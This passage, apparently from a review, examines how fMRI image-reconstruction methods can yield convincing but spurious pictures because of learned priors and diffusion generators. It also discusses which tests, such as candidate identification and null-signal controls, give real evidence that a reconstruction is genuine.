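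The translator thus also has a learned prior. If the feature and the noise are normally distributed, multiplying by v / (v + 0.25) gives the average feature value for that recording, just as an ideal decoder trained on squared error returns an average image. The translator learned this prior from the pictures people saw in the scanner, while the generator learned its prior separately from a much larger collection.

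In a simulation, Shirakawa and colleagues varied only the diversity of the training data. They drew features from different numbers of clusters, turned them into artificial brain activity with a fixed linear map, and added noise. Ridge regression then learned the reverse map, always from 500,000 samples. It identified new samples from the training clusters with 100% accuracy. For samples from a cluster left out of training, accuracy rose from 0% with few training clusters to 100% with many.

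The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. It would have grown exponentially if the training set had to contain every combination of features. The training data only has to vary in every direction, since the regression can then combine the directions in new ways. Miyawaki and colleagues had demonstrated the same principle with real recordings in 2008. They trained separate decoders for small regions of a 10 × 10 grid of black and white squares, using only 400 random patterns. The decoders could then reconstruct letters and crosses, although the grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ images.

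The simulation assumes that brain activity depends linearly on the features, so its results don't show how many kinds of photograph a real experiment would need. The derivation also assumes that the regression uses the same voxels for every feature. Choosing different voxels for different features, as iCNN and some other earlier methods did, can make the predictions more independent. More complex translators don't necessarily avoid the problem, and Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that their flexibility could make it worse.

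### Two causes of one wrong picture

These tests help explain why the diffusion methods produced realistic scenes when people had viewed plain shapes. The translator had been trained only on photographs, so it probably predicted features close to those of familiar scenes. The diffusion model then made the wrong content look real. Given equally wrong features, a generator with a weaker prior might have returned a garbled image, which viewers could have recognized as a failure.

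The remedies also differ. Replacing the diffusion model wouldn't supply content that the translator can't predict, and more varied training pictures wouldn't help a generator that fails the recovery check even with perfect features. Not every diffusion model is likely to fail. Shirakawa and colleagues point to a 2023 study in which Cheng and colleagues reconstructed what people saw during visual illusions, and say that its diffusion model relied only on visual features.

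The generator's training data may cause another problem. NSD's photographs come from COCO, a public collection that was probably included in the web data used to train CLIP and the diffusion models. Shirakawa and colleagues can't rule out that these models had adapted to the test pictures. They suggest testing on pictures that have never been online.

### How much a convincing picture proves

Many studies support their reconstructions with *pairwise identification*, which asks whether the output is closer to the original than to one other test picture. A method that recovers only the category of a picture can score very well on this test. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories. Against a picture from the same category the method can only guess, and against one from another category it succeeds with probability q. Its accuracy is then about

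0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

With q = 1, this is 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and almost 99% for forty. Pairwise accuracy also stayed above 50% for many of the clusters that Shirakawa and colleagues left out of training, even though the translator couldn't identify the clusters themselves.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use Bayes' rule to measure how strongly passing a test supports the claim that a reconstruction is genuine. They call a reconstruction genuine if it carries information from the brain activity beyond the category and the generator's prior. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a genuine reconstruction passes the test, divided by the probability that a spurious one does. Multiplying the prior odds that a reconstruction is genuine by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. The last column of the table shows the result for a reconstruction that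 had an even chance of being genuine before the test.

| Test | Genuine passes | Spurious passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability genuine after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture looks realistic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| It identifies the original among 100 candidates | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% |

Kamitani and Shirakawa chose these probabilities to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them. Realism was better evidence when few methods could produce a realistic image. A diffusion model makes spurious pictures look realistic too, which brings the ratio close to 1.

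The ratio of 90 depends on the choice of candidates. If the 100 candidates are spread evenly over 40 categories, a method that recovers only the category succeeds 40% of the time, and the ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend drawing the wrong candidates from the same category as the original. Keeping the best of five independent attempts also weakens the evidence, because it raises a 1% chance of success to 4.9%. This lowers the ratio to about 18 if genuine reconstructions still pass 90% of the time.

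A test also gives little information if it measures the features the method was built to match. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a preprint in which their own group reanalyzed another team's study and reconstructed images from predicted CLIP features alone. The images differed substantially from the originals, yet pairwise accuracy was about 75% when measured with CLIP. It was close to the 50% expected from guessing when measured with pixel correlation.

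### Newer methods and a stricter control

Some newer methods have been tested on pictures unlike their training photographs. Zhang and colleagues compiled scores from two reports on NSD-Imagery, which uses six complex scenes and six simple shapes to test methods trained on NSD. Five of the scenes come from a part of NSD not used for training, while the shapes look nothing like NSD's photographs. Raters chose between two reconstructions by the same method, one made from the brain activity recorded for the picture and one from different brain activity. Both had the same prior, so a realistic style gave neither an advantage. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for seen pictures, where guessing gives 50%.

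| Method | Complex scenes | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|
| iCNN | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 88.5 | 71.8 |
| MindEye | 89.3 | 79.3 |
| MindEye2 | 90.6 | 75.5 |
| MIRAGE | 87.7 | 80.8 |

The last four methods use diffusion models, and they score 7 to 17 points lower on shapes than on scenes, while iCNN scores slightly higher on shapes. This supports the view that the diffusion methods depend partly on familiar content. But all four score far above 50% on shapes, and MindEye and MIRAGE do better there than iCNN, so their translators must pass on some information about unfamiliar pictures. The scores don't show how closely the outputs resemble the shapes, because raters only had to decide which of two images came closer.

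Takagi and Nishimoto's method did no better than guessing, even for scenes. It did better in Shirakawa and colleagues' replication, where it captured the content of NSD photographs. The reason for the difference is unclear.

Asking people to imagine the pictures tests the methods on a weaker signal. MindEye2 scored highest on seen scenes, but it fell to 64.8% for imagined scenes and 50.2% for imagined shapes. MIRAGE fell only to 83.2% and 73.9%. A method's accuracy on a clear signal may therefore poorly predict its accuracy on a weak one, although these comparisons involve only a dozen pictures.

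Zhang and colleagues also propose a *null-signal control* that measures how much of a score depends on the brain activity. It runs the finished method on activity recorded for a different picture, with the same random seeds, and subtracts the new score from the original. Unlike voxel shuffling, this keeps the activity realistic. They recommend doing it twice, once with activity for any other picture and once with activity for another picture of the same category.

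For example, suppose a method scores 85% with brain activity for the correct picture, 75% with activity for another picture of the same category, and 50% with activity for an arbitrary picture. Of the 35 points above chance, 25 require only the category, and 10 depend on the particular picture. Those 10 points wouldn't prove that every visible detail came from the brain. Zhang and colleagues propose the measure and say it still needs validation on independent data.

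They also examined ten studies of imagined pictures. One study fully described a suitable null control, and five partly described one. None reported a recovery check or an analysis of clusters in the training pictures, although neither requires new brain recordings.
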